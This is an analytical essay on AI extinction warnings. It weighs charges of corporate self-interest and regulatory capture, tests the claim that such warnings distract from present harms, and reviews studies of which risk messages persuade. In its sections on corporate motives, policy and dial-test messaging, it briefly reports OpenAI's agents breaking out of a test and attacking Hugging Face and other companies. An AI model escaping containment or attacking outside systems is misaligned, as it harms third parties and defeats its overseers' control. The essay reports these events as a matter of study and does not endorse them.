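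Regulatory capture means that rules come to serve the industry they are supposed to restrain. It can happen without bribery. Suppose that complying with a safety law costs any AI company $10 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a firm that brings in $10 billion, but half of revenue for a start-up that brings in $20 million. The large firm might support the law just because it burdens smaller competitors more.

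Amodei answered for Anthropic a week later. He pointed to SB 53, the California law that Anthropic had supported that autumn, whose heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This is a good reply to the charge about start-ups, because a company trying to crush small rivals would not want them exempted. It is a weaker reply to the general charge, because Anthropic already published the kind of safety plans SB 53 requires. Anthropic therefore had to change little to comply, and the law may have inconvenienced larger competitors more.

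OpenAI's behaviour fits the accusation less well. In May 2023 Altman told the Senate that the government should license the most powerful AI systems, which is what a company seeking regulatory capture would ask for. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead. OpenAI had also opposed California's earlier safety bill, SB 1047, and Brockman later funded Leading the Future's campaign for light regulation. If the 2023 warnings were meant to win a licensing system that would protect OpenAI from competitors, the company dropped that plan as soon as legislators began to write binding rules.

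Critics on the left draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same warnings. They say that talk of extinction distracts governments and so helps companies escape regulation, whereas Sacks said it was leading to regulation. Each may be right about some company at some time. But a critic who attributes a firm's opposition to a law to greed, and its support to regulatory capture, isn't testing the charge, because either position would count as evidence for it.

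### Testing the charge of self-interest

If companies warn of extinction in order to sell AI, the warnings should appear in their advertising. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. The commercials offer help with a book club or a child's fan letter. Companies could still be using the warnings to attract investors, but the commercials suggest that marketing departments don't think fear sells subscriptions.

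Several of the companies with the most to sell play down the dangers of AI, although this view implies that they should warn the most. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip-maker Nvidia and has probably gained more from the AI boom than anyone, regularly argues against doomsday talk, and Meta's leaders did not sign the 2023 statement. Both companies attract plenty of investors without predicting catastrophe.

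The warnings can also hurt the companies that make them. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compares them to Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. Axios reported that people outside the laboratories increasingly heard a safety alarm, and that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence. A company that only wanted publicity before selling shares could surely have found a less risky way to get it.

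Jordan says that young employees who resign from AI companies claim to be giving up money but already have their stock options, and that resigning lets them feel virtuous and important. That may be true of some. But those options lose value if governments halt AI, so former employees who hold them and call for a slowdown are arguing against their own financial interest. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth as a result. OpenAI later let him keep them.

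Many prominent people who warn about AI don't work for the companies that build it. The journalist Garrison Lovely interviewed Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, among others, for Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, and all three were still worried. Such people may enjoy the attention, and some raise money for institutes, but they don't sell AI models.

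This evidence counts heavily against the idea that the extinction warning is a marketing invention, but much less against Serazio's milder claim that a sincere warning can also serve as advertising. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) judged from long experience of corporate spin that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". The commentator Liron Shapira, whom he quotes, agreed that Anthropic's staff were worried but thought their worry made things worse, because a company that fears AI and builds it anyway "makes it okay for anybody to build AI". In *Import AI 458* (2026), Clark wrote that slowing down would probably be good if the world could do it together, but that without coordination development would continue at "breakneck" speed. He may well believe this, though the belief also lets him keep his job.

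### What a motive can show

Clark might be right even if his motives were terrible. A warning is still worth checking when the person giving it stands to profit from being believed.

A speaker's motive affects how strong a warning is as evidence. Suppose 50 of 1,000 imaginary technologies are truly dangerous, and the makers of all 1,000 would warn the public 90% of the time whether the danger was real or not. They would issue 900 warnings, 45 of them true, so a listener who put the chance of danger at 5% before hearing a warning should still put it at 5% afterward. Now suppose the speakers would warn 60% of the time when the danger was real and 10% of the time when it wasn't. They would issue 30 true warnings and 95 false ones, so a warning should raise the listener's estimate from 5% to 24%.

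A self-serving warning deserves to be ignored, but it would be a reason to feel safer only if companies tended to hide real dangers and advertise imaginary ones. Tobacco companies hid a real danger for decades, as self-interest usually leads a firm to do. The comparison isn't perfect, since nobody buys more cigarettes because they are deadly, whereas "too powerful" might make an AI model sound impressive. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) get the balance about right when they allow that the executives' reasons may be selfish but still call dismissing the danger potentially catastrophic.

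The same discount for self-interest applies to everyone else. Sacks was a technology investor before he joined the White House, and Bender and Hanna have a book to sell. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026) says that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. Wishful thinking may explain the essay's readership, but it isn't evidence about how long AI will take to spread through the economy.

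A company's motives matter most when outsiders can't check its claims. When OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked other companies, its motives hardly mattered, because the victims could confirm or deny it and the admission was embarrassing. METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's work is harder to check. Anthropic commissioned the report and removed the evidence METR had found most useful, on the grounds that it might help competitors. That may be the real reason, but readers have to trust a company that was about to sell shares, and faster-improving AI would make those shares more attractive.

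## Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Even a sincere and accurate warning could do damage if it drew attention away from a more pressing problem. Many critics argue that extinction warnings do this, because the more people talk about AI killing everyone, the less they do about the harm it already causes, such as biased decisions, lost jobs and surveillance. Researchers call this claim the distraction hypothesis.

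In June 2023, four weeks after the one-sentence statement on extinction, the editors of the journal Nature made the most prominent argument that such warnings distract from present harms. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) quotes their advice to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" and their view that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The editors also thought the warnings helped technology firms.

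Natasha Lennard (2026) made the case again in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept in September, just after Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk had called for slower development. She wrote that whatever the executives believed, talk of existential risk was "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". She found the timing suspicious because people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms.

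Critics disagree about whether anyone intends to distract. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who sees the warnings as a diversion tactic by people heavily invested in AI companies. It also cites the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that focusing on existential risk threatens to distract from near-term harms.

Extinction warnings distract from present harms only if attention is limited and the attention they receive would otherwise have gone to those harms. If a newspaper drops a story about a football manager to make room for one about extinction, for example, it hasn't reduced its coverage of present harms such as biased software.

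### Price's reply to Nature

The philosopher Huw Price helped found a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, so he is not neutral. He accuses Nature's editors of ignoring a basic rule of safety, that the worse a possible disaster is, the smaller the chance of it that people should take seriously. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the day before that rubber seals might fail in the cold, and managers overruled them. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophe, but the physicist Richard Feynman found that its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

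Price suggests the record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from AI. The 5% median in the AI Impacts survey is 500,000 times higher. Even if the researchers overestimated the danger a thousandfold, it would still be 500 times Price's limit. Anyone who wants to set the subject aside therefore has to be extremely sure of being right, and Price doubts that the editors had the expertise to be that sure.

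Price's argument is a good answer to the claim that extinction deserves no attention, but it doesn't establish how much attention extinction deserves. A funder could take the risk seriously and give it 1% of a research budget, or 50%. The argument is compatible with the position in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* (2025), which accepts that policymakers need to understand the existential threat but recommends that they spend most of their time and energy on more urgent risks because resources are limited.

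He would rather not choose, and points out that rules made now will constrain what governments can do later. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, also wanted people to discuss both. Even Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that work on present concerns, such as military misuse, would help prevent long-term disasters. Some policies serve both purposes. A law requiring companies to report serious incidents could cover a chatbot that encourages suicide and an agent that escapes from a test. But time spent checking whether a model can help make a biological weapon can't also be spent checking whether it rejects black applicants for mortgages.

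Another objection concerned timing. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and that signatories who feared existing systems or their immediate successors should shut down their data centres at once. That objection has weakened, since by September 2026 Amodei was worried about the next 6 to 12 months, and OpenAI says it paused work on its most capable models.

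### Testing the claim on 10,800 people

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the main test of whether warnings distract individual people. The two political scientists, from the University of Zurich, ran three online survey experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They preregistered each study, publishing their hypotheses before collecting the data, which makes it harder to search the data for a convenient result.

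One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about immediate dangers, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

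Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. Depending on the study, they judged whether AI was capable of causing each one, how likely it was within ten years, and how big its impact would be. The table shows how the answers of people who had read the extinction headlines differed from the control group's.

| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
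| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 (p under 0.01) | – | +0.25 (p = 0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 (p under 0.01) | – | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 people in every 100 moving up one point and the rest not changing. So the headlines made catastrophe modestly more believable. In Study 1, they also made people think AI was more capable of causing present harms, which is the opposite of distraction. Perhaps a frightening story about AI makes people more afraid of AI in general.

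The fall of 0.42 in Study 2 is the only result that suggests distraction. People who had just read about extinction thought present harms would matter somewhat less if they happened, perhaps because a biased loan decision looks small by comparison. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers conventionally want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because Study 2 tested 27 hypotheses, which made it more likely that some differences would appear by chance. After the adjustment, the p-value for this fall was just above 0.05.

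Study 2's p-value of 0.051 is too close to 0.05 to justify dismissing its result. A better reason for doubt is that Study 3, with 60% more participants, found a small rise instead, which could easily be due to chance. Study 3 was not an exact replication, since it included no Britons and had people rate every statement instead of one picked at random. The effect could still exist only in Britain, but chance seems a more likely explanation for Study 2's result.

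People rated present harms above existential risks on capability and likelihood, whatever they had read. They rated the two about the same on impact. That is strange if taken literally, since an existential catastrophe would kill everyone, but a scale that stops at 10 leaves little room to show that one terrible outcome is far worse than another.

The article reports no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a weaker claim than the "do not distract" in its title. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi concludes that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". But participants could rate every danger a 9, so they never had to choose between dangers as an editor with one front page does. They also saw the headlines only once, while a real reader might see hundreds over several years.

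### Newspaper space

Many critics worry more about what editors, funders and legislators do than about what readers think. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, treats the Zurich experiments as evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis that extinction warnings distract individuals from present harms, but leaves open whether they distract institutions. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible.

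Extinction did not dominate the news when critics first complained about it. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) examined English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They found 16,312 articles that reported negative effects of AI and used a language model to sort them into categories, with some articles in more than one. Existential risk appeared in 7.2% of the articles, compared with about 25% for economic harms, 13.6% for privacy and 13.0% for discrimination. Environmental damage appeared in only 1.9%, so critics who cared mainly about data centres had more reason to feel ignored.

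The language model often disagreed with the human coders, and the researchers could collect only articles that were free to read. A single average for almost three years also can't show whether stories about bias became rarer when extinction reached the headlines in mid-2023. The results depend on the categories, too. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, put 20% of American articles under "AI system safety, failures and limitations". Under that heading, right-leaning outlets tended to write about extinction and left-leaning ones about chatbots with weak safeguards, so quoting the 20% as the share of articles about extinction would overstate it.

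Present dangers have become more prominent in recent coverage. In *Perceptions of AI*, Sanchis (2026) analysed 6,006 articles from the first half of 2026 for CARMA, a firm that measures publicity for companies. AI operating beyond human oversight was the leading risk in 2025 coverage, but cybercrime, misinformation, surveillance and autonomous weapons overtook it. Loss of oversight is a much broader subject than extinction, and the articles predate the warnings of September.

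The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tracks news reports of incidents in which AI caused harm or could have. According to its monitor, these incidents seem to be getting more coverage but have fallen as a share of all AI news, although *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a presentation of the same data, describes the share as stable. A falling share wouldn't prove that extinction warnings distract from present harms, because more stories about new products or share prices could also cause it. The share can also fall without any loss of coverage. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 stories a month on the dangers of AI, 93 of them about present harms. If it runs 140 after a wave of extinction warnings, still with 93 about present harms, their share drops from 93% to 66%, even though readers get as many of them as before.

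Present harms also compete with one another for media coverage. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts reports into 14 themes and finds that some gain coverage over time while others lose it. Privacy may have lost more coverage to deepfakes than to extinction warnings.

The autumn of 2026 provides a rough test of Lennard's version. Axios reported that Americans had been turning against AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before extinction became a mainstream topic. In September the extinction warnings were louder than they had been for years, yet in November voters rejected data centres in almost every ballot measure. With results that lopsided, the warnings probably didn't distract many of those voters.

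### Money and staff

Donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on extinction risk from AI, but that money was diverted from AI's present harms only if they would otherwise have spent it there. Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), a leading funder of this work, also pays for malaria prevention and better treatment of farm animals. If its staff stopped believing that AI could cause extinction, they would probably move the money to malaria or pandemics before they moved it to work on biased software.

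The hypothesis that extinction warnings distract from present harms is more plausible for public bodies, which have a fixed number of staff to assign. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would focus on the most serious risks, not on bias or freedom of speech. This openly set aside one present harm, bias, but the serious risks included fraud and child sexual abuse, which are also present harms, as well as chemical weapons. The government may also have been thinking more about the Trump administration's dislike of work on bias than about extinction.

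### Bills and laws

American states pass most of the country's AI laws, and few of them address catastrophic risks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) tracked 210 bills in 42 states that could affect private companies. Twenty had passed, and their most common subjects were health care, chatbots and safeguards for innovation. California and New York passed bills on the most powerful models, and legislators in Rhode Island, Michigan and Illinois introduced similar ones.

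*Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) reports that states had enacted another 109 AI laws and 28 on data centres by 1 July 2026. Fourteen of the AI laws regulated companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, and at least six limited how health insurers use AI. On the most powerful models, Illinois legislators had passed a safety bill and Connecticut had protected whistleblowers. In 2025, California and New York were the only states to enact safety laws for such models, and the only ones to enact companion chatbot laws. Both regulate technology more eagerly than most states, so this doesn't prove that one kind of law helps the other, but concern about catastrophe didn't stop them from protecting children.

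Bias is the exception. Babwah Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection against discrimination by algorithms, and Colorado greatly narrowed the law it had passed in 2024. Extinction warnings are an unlikely cause, even though someone who predicted in 2023 that bias would drop off the agenda could claim to have been right. In December 2025 President Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold broadband money, but signalled that laws on child safety and data centres would be spared. States then legislated heavily on those two subjects, and Babwah Brennen thinks the order helped shape their choices. The race with China, which the administration gives as its reason for light regulation, probably did more to weaken laws against bias than fear of extinction did.

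Other present harms also get little government attention. Researchers at MIT had a language model rate about 1,000 documents on governing AI, mostly proposals from the US federal government. Environmental harm, concentration of power and economic devaluation were among the least covered risks. Security flaws, privacy and transparency were among the most covered, so the documents were not focused on extinction instead.

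Present harms don't automatically gain the attention that extinction loses. Brookings welcomed that policymakers had moved away from existential risk at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, but at the same summit US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

Legislators have spent more time on extinction since September 2026. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted, according to UnHerd (2026). In Washington, Bernie Sanders called senators to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". It is too early to tell whether the bill or the briefing displaced a bill on present harms.

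### What would settle it

If extinction warnings distract from present harms, those harms will get less attention than they would have without the warnings. A group planning to brief 200 legislators on extinction could test this by briefing 100 of them, chosen at random, a year before the rest. Researchers could then count the bills, questions and hearings on jobs, bias, surveillance and child safety that each half produced during that year. The critics would be right about legislatures if the briefed half did clearly less on these subjects, and wrong, at least about briefings of this kind, if it did as much or more.

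Researchers could compare the number of newspaper stories on present harms, rather than their share of coverage, in the weeks before and after May 2023 and September 2026. A drop at newspapers that covered the warnings heavily, with no drop at those that hardly mentioned them, would be good evidence of distraction, even though coverage can't be randomly assigned. To study funders, researchers could look at grant applications on present harms that were narrowly rejected and at what was funded instead.

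## Which messages change minds, and which lead people to act

Some campaigners who fear AI could cause human extinction talk about jobs and children instead, because they expect to persuade more people that way. Others think a blunt warning about extinction works better. Researchers and consultants have begun to test these hunches, along with the usual advice to tell a story about one person, quote insiders, and never frighten people without offering a remedy. Very few of their tests record what people do after seeing a message.

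### Ranking eighteen messages

The case for talking about jobs and children rests largely on a ranking of messages from one survey. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans over two days in October 2025. They wrote three messages on each of six themes. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle, those about inequality and mental health ranked lower, and those about existential risk came last.

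The survey used maximum difference scaling, a form of forced-choice ranking. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four of the 18 messages, chosen at random. For each question, people picked the message most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition, and the one least likely to. Each message therefore appeared about 3.3 times per person (60 showings divided by 18 messages), or roughly 3,500 times in the whole survey. The simplest score is the number of "most" choices minus the number of "least" choices, divided by the number of showings. A message with 1,200 "most" choices and 500 "least" choices would score 700 divided by 3,500, or 0.2.

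Every question produces one "most" and one "least", so the scores across all 18 messages add up to zero. Some message would come first and another last whether all 18 led people to act or none did. As with any forced-choice ranking, the scores show relative appeal, not changed beliefs or action.

The winning theme, jobs, also has a weakness as a call to action. People in focus groups cared a great deal about jobs, but they rarely connected their own job to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

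With only three messages per theme, one bad message can sharply lower a theme's average score. This happened to mental health, which would have scored about zero without a message about a chatbot therapist who "made me doubt what's even real anymore". Better-written messages might likewise have raised the score for existential risk. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk came last "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 and second from last in some other groups.

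The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. They take the risk of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want that theme to lose. They hope that anger over harms such as a teenager's suicide after talking to a chatbot will produce laws on safety testing, audits and liability that also guard against catastrophe. They concede that such a campaign could achieve nothing beyond age limits for chatbots. *From catastrophic to concrete*, the Centre for Future Generations' summary of the paper, omits that doubt and concludes that the strategy "creates the conditions for successful regulatory change".

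Messages about jobs also did well in a very different test. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) draws on survey experiments with more than 1,000 social media videos. The firm, which works for Democrats, measured how much each video raised support for the party, and videos that combined AI with economic populism did best. In the sample script, AI is "projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years, with no source given, while corporations keep the profits. The script's remedy is a guaranteed job, health care and housing, paid for by billionaires and corporations.

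ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from a think tank whose donors include technology companies, calls the survey "a Democratic Party messaging document". That fairly describes the survey's purpose, and it limits what the result means for AI. The videos helped a party, but that doesn't show that they made people more worried about AI or more supportive of safety laws. A promise to protect incomes of up to $250,000 might be popular even without any mention of AI.

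### What a warning does to its readers

An experiment by Risa Palm and two colleagues, published in Science Communication in 2025 and funded by Georgia State University, tested whether messages change minds. In May 2024, they gave some Americans a mock news article of about 400 words on how AI would improve jobs, medicine, public safety and education. Others read one of similar length on how AI would damage the same things. Everyone saw a one-sentence definition of AI, and a control group read nothing else. The table shows how far each article moved its readers from the control group's answers, on scales from 1 to 7.

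| What people rated | Article on benefits | Article on dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Expected effect of AI on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | no clear change | +0.21 |

The dangers described in Palm's articles changed people's views two or three times as much as the benefits did, though the benefits also had an effect. In an earlier experiment with single sentences, 58% of people who saw no message supported developing AI, compared with 59% of those who read a hopeful sentence and 55% of those who read one that mentioned the end of humanity. A full article apparently has more effect than a single sentence, but Palm's articles made many claims at once, so it's impossible to tell which ones changed people's views. Most of the dangers were also everyday concerns,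 such as surveillance or students who never learn to write.

The comparison is flawed because the researchers dismissed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read. The control group ended up with 1,330 people, and the two groups given articles had 829 and 877. If the groups started out the same size, about a third of the readers were dismissed. Those who remained were probably more patient than the control group, and patient people may view AI differently.

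*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), funded by the US National Science Foundation and the South Korean government, tested texts closer to the extinction warning. Ninety-seven people read extracts from three published articles about catastrophic risks, one of which compared the power of AI with that of nuclear weapons. The study measured the evidence with Bayes factors, which here show how many times better the data fit the hypothesis that views changed than the hypothesis that they stayed the same. A factor below about 3 is weak evidence. Belief that AI is good for society and confidence in safety testing both fell, with factors of about 147,000 and 37 respectively.

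The result was inconclusive for the belief that people might lose control of AI. This is odd, because loss of control is a large part of such warnings. The readers may have already believed it, or 97 people may have been too few.

The analysis compared these readers only with their own earlier answers. The question about society was the same both times, so that result is fairly solid. But the questions about safety testing and loss of control changed between the two surveys, so the average could have moved just because the second set was harder. Four other groups answered the same two surveys without reading the warning, and comparing the 97 readers with them would have dealt with this problem.

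At a Harvard talk, Kestin and Soares measured an average rise of about six points in attendees' estimates of the chance of catastrophe. The average rise was larger among people who had heard less about the subject beforehand.

| How much people had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
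| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The fall among experts amounts to two people. The rest of the pattern makes sense, because people who already know the arguments have had time to take them into account. If the pattern holds for the wider public, each new round of warnings will move fewer people than the last. Even in this audience, 54 of 89 people gave the same answer before and after. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but people chose from ranges, most of them 15 or 20 points wide, so a few people moving up one range can raise the median that much.

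An older set of surveys, reported in *Paper summary the effectiveness of AI existential risk*, found a rise of almost the same size. The 500 people who saw media items about extinction raised their average estimate from 13.5% to 20.3%, but these surveys also had no comparison group. *Effective AI Outreach* relies on an even weaker measure. In that pilot, people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks, and 79% then reported that their concern had increased. They may have said so partly because they could easily guess which answer the researcher wanted.

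Hoes and Gilardi used a control group and found that extinction headlines made catastrophe more believable by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. This is probably the best single estimate of the effect of a brief extinction warning.

### Describing machines as if they were people

Critics of AI hype often object to human-like words for machines. They say "hallucination", for example, suggests that a chatbot perceives things, and they worry that such language makes the public overestimate AI. Hou and colleagues mainly wanted to test whether it does. They gave another 718 people seven or eight pages about either language models or the recommendation systems that suggest films and products. Some read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read a version that referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

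The wording hardly mattered. The evidence favoured no difference between the two versions on 12 of 13 measures, which covered blame for accidents, loss of control, jobs, safety testing and AI's effect on society, and was inconclusive on the other. The result covers only readers who passed a comprehension test and only a single sitting, so years of headlines about machines that think could still have an effect. In a German experiment with 862 people, however, machine-like wording in a news article modestly raised trust in AI.

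Telling people directly what AI is may do more than choosing verbs carefully. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which 250 Americans each read one of five short definitions of AI as a process that finds patterns in data. Their answers to factual questions improved, and the two best definitions made readers less likely to think of AI as conscious. Still, only 21% of participants felt their understanding had changed. Everyone also read a definition, so part of the improvement may have come from answering the same questions twice.

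FrameWorks later tested messages about biased AI on 7,867 adults, with a control group and a minimum reading time. Few other tests of AI messages are as large or as careful. But the fieldwork began in July 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and ended in March 2023. The public has since spent years talking to chatbots and may respond differently.

### One victim or many

Charities have long believed that donors give more to one named child than to a million anonymous ones. In a 2007 experiment, Americans gave an average of $2.38 when they read about Rokia, a hungry girl in Mali, and $1.14 when they read statistics about hunger in Africa. Psychologists call this the identifiable victim effect. A larger attempt to repeat the experiment, published in 2023, did not find the effect.

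Tabi Ward tested whether stories about one victim raise more concern about AI than statistics do, in an honours thesis summarised in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*. Her team had 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about a danger such as a biased facial recognition system, a deepfake or a harmful chatbot. Half the stories followed one victim, and the others gave the scale of the problem in numbers. Every kind of story raised concern, but those about one victim raised it more.

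The extra effect was about 0.06 points on the rating scale, which is too small to be of much practical use, and a smaller study would not have detected it. The team attributes it to vividness, because people rated the stories about individuals as more vivid, and adjusting for those ratings removed most of the difference. That is plausible, but people gave both ratings after reading, and a worrying story may seem vivid because it is worrying.

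The most compelling story was about a single victim of a nerve agent that someone had designed with AI. Unlike the others, it was fictional and set in the future. So a writer can make a danger concrete before it has happened, which should encourage people who want to warn about catastrophe. Extinction is harder to portray through a single victim because it would kill everyone.

A story about one person can also leave readers with the wrong lesson. They may conclude that one boy needed better parents or that one company needed a better filter. *The As-If Machine* (2026), a paper on software that helps people write stories about how a distant policy risk might affect their own lives, cites research in which accounts of individual cases failed to change attitudes towards systems. Campaigners who want a law therefore have to explain how the wider system contributed to the case.

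### A real incident in place of executives

Consultants have also used dial tests on a complete script. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds in July and August 2026, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The script began with harms people already recognised, such as lost jobs and damage to children. It then moved on to emerging dangers and possible catastrophes, and ended with remedies, including government testing, a "kill switch", compulsory incident reports and stronger controls on chip exports.

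In the first round, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced that argument with the story of how OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of it, many were horrified, and conservatives now found catastrophe plausible.

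This is useful evidence for anyone writing a speech, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the incident, because the second script made other changes too. It admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and participants responded by naming films such as *Terminator* and *2001*. It also replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber, which had failed because users didn't feel any dumber, with the argument that AI is dehumanising. The summary doesn't include the sample size, the scores or the client's name, so readers can't check its claim of "a sizable persuasive effect".

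If the incident did make the difference, the reason may be that an event is better evidence than an opinion, or that conservatives distrust those three men. An experiment on a different subject slightly supports the first explanation. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested how 2,142 Americans responded to messages about AI's effect on the environment, using a control group and a plan published in advance. A negative message raised support for regulation, and it hardly mattered who delivered it.

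Participants in the first round also supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, and this finding may matter more for strategy. A campaigner who wants only safety tests and incident reports might therefore leave out extinction. A campaigner who wants a treaty to stop superintelligence could hardly leave it out, because job losses alone would be a weak reason for inspecting other countries' data centres.

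The script for the abundance story did badly. Participants did not believe its claims about health, food and economic growth, or that AI would be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. But Engagious calls this the "opposition script", and a campaign that believed in abundance might have written a better one, since a plain article about AI's benefits raised support for AI in Palm's experiment.

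### Fear, death and a workable remedy

Trippenbach and colleagues use terror management theory, which psychologists developed in the 1980s, to partly explain why messages about extinction did poorly. According to the theory, people become anxious when reminded of death and defend themselves by clinging to their existing worldview and pushing the reminder away. A slogan such as "everyone dies" would then get people's attention but immediately lose it.

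The ranking fits this explanation poorly. Weapons of mass destruction also bring mass death to mind, yet they ranked above inequality and mental health. When focus groups discussed children, they kept returning to teenagers who had killed themselves. About twenty laboratories have also tried and failed to reproduce one of the theory's classic results. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they are borrowing the theory from other subjects and have no direct evidence that it applies to AI.

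People who reject the extinction warning give a simpler reason. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* analysed the reasons Americans gave in 2023 for disagreeing with the one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). The most common theme, by a wide margin, was that other priorities mattered more. People don't always know their own motives, and someone avoiding the thought of death might well give this answer. But someone who had calmly considered the risk and thought it unlikely would give it too.

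Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that people engage most with what affects them personally. They say the 1983 television film *The Day After*, about nuclear war, influenced the public because many viewers still remembered the Second World War. That may be right, but an explanation devised after the film succeeded is weak evidence for the general claim. At least on jobs, people worry more about society than about themselves. Blue Rose Research found that 77% of Americans were concerned about AI eliminating entire industries, while 56% were concerned that it would cost them or a relative a job in the next year.

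Research on fear appeals, messages that try to change behaviour by frightening people, offers more practical advice. In the best-known theory, which the communication scholar Kim Witte published in 1992, people who hear a threat first judge whether it is serious and likely to affect them. If so, they judge whether the proposed remedy would work and whether they could carry it out. People who think they can do something about the danger try to reduce it, while those who think they can't try to reduce their fear instead, by denying the danger or changing the subject.

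In a 1965 experiment at Yale, students read about tetanus, and some also got a map to the clinic and help planning when to go. About 28% of those who got this help had the injection, compared with 3% of those who only read about the disease. More frightening versions of the reading changed students' stated intentions but made little difference to whether they went.

A frightening message can work without telling people what they can do about the threat, but telling them helps. A 2015 review of 127 papers on fear appeals found that these messages had a moderate effect on average. Including what people could do made them more effective, but leaving it out didn't make them backfire.

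The extinction warning looks weak by Witte's standard because, unlike a student who can walk to a clinic, one reader can't bring about a treaty between the United States and China. The Engagious script comes closest to following the theory, because it presents the threat and then the remedies. But everyone heard both, so the results can't show whether the remedies made a difference. A proper test would use four texts: a mild and a severe threat, each with and without a remedy the reader could help bring about. None of these studies did that, so the advice to pair fear with hope comes mostly from research on health.

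### From opinion to action

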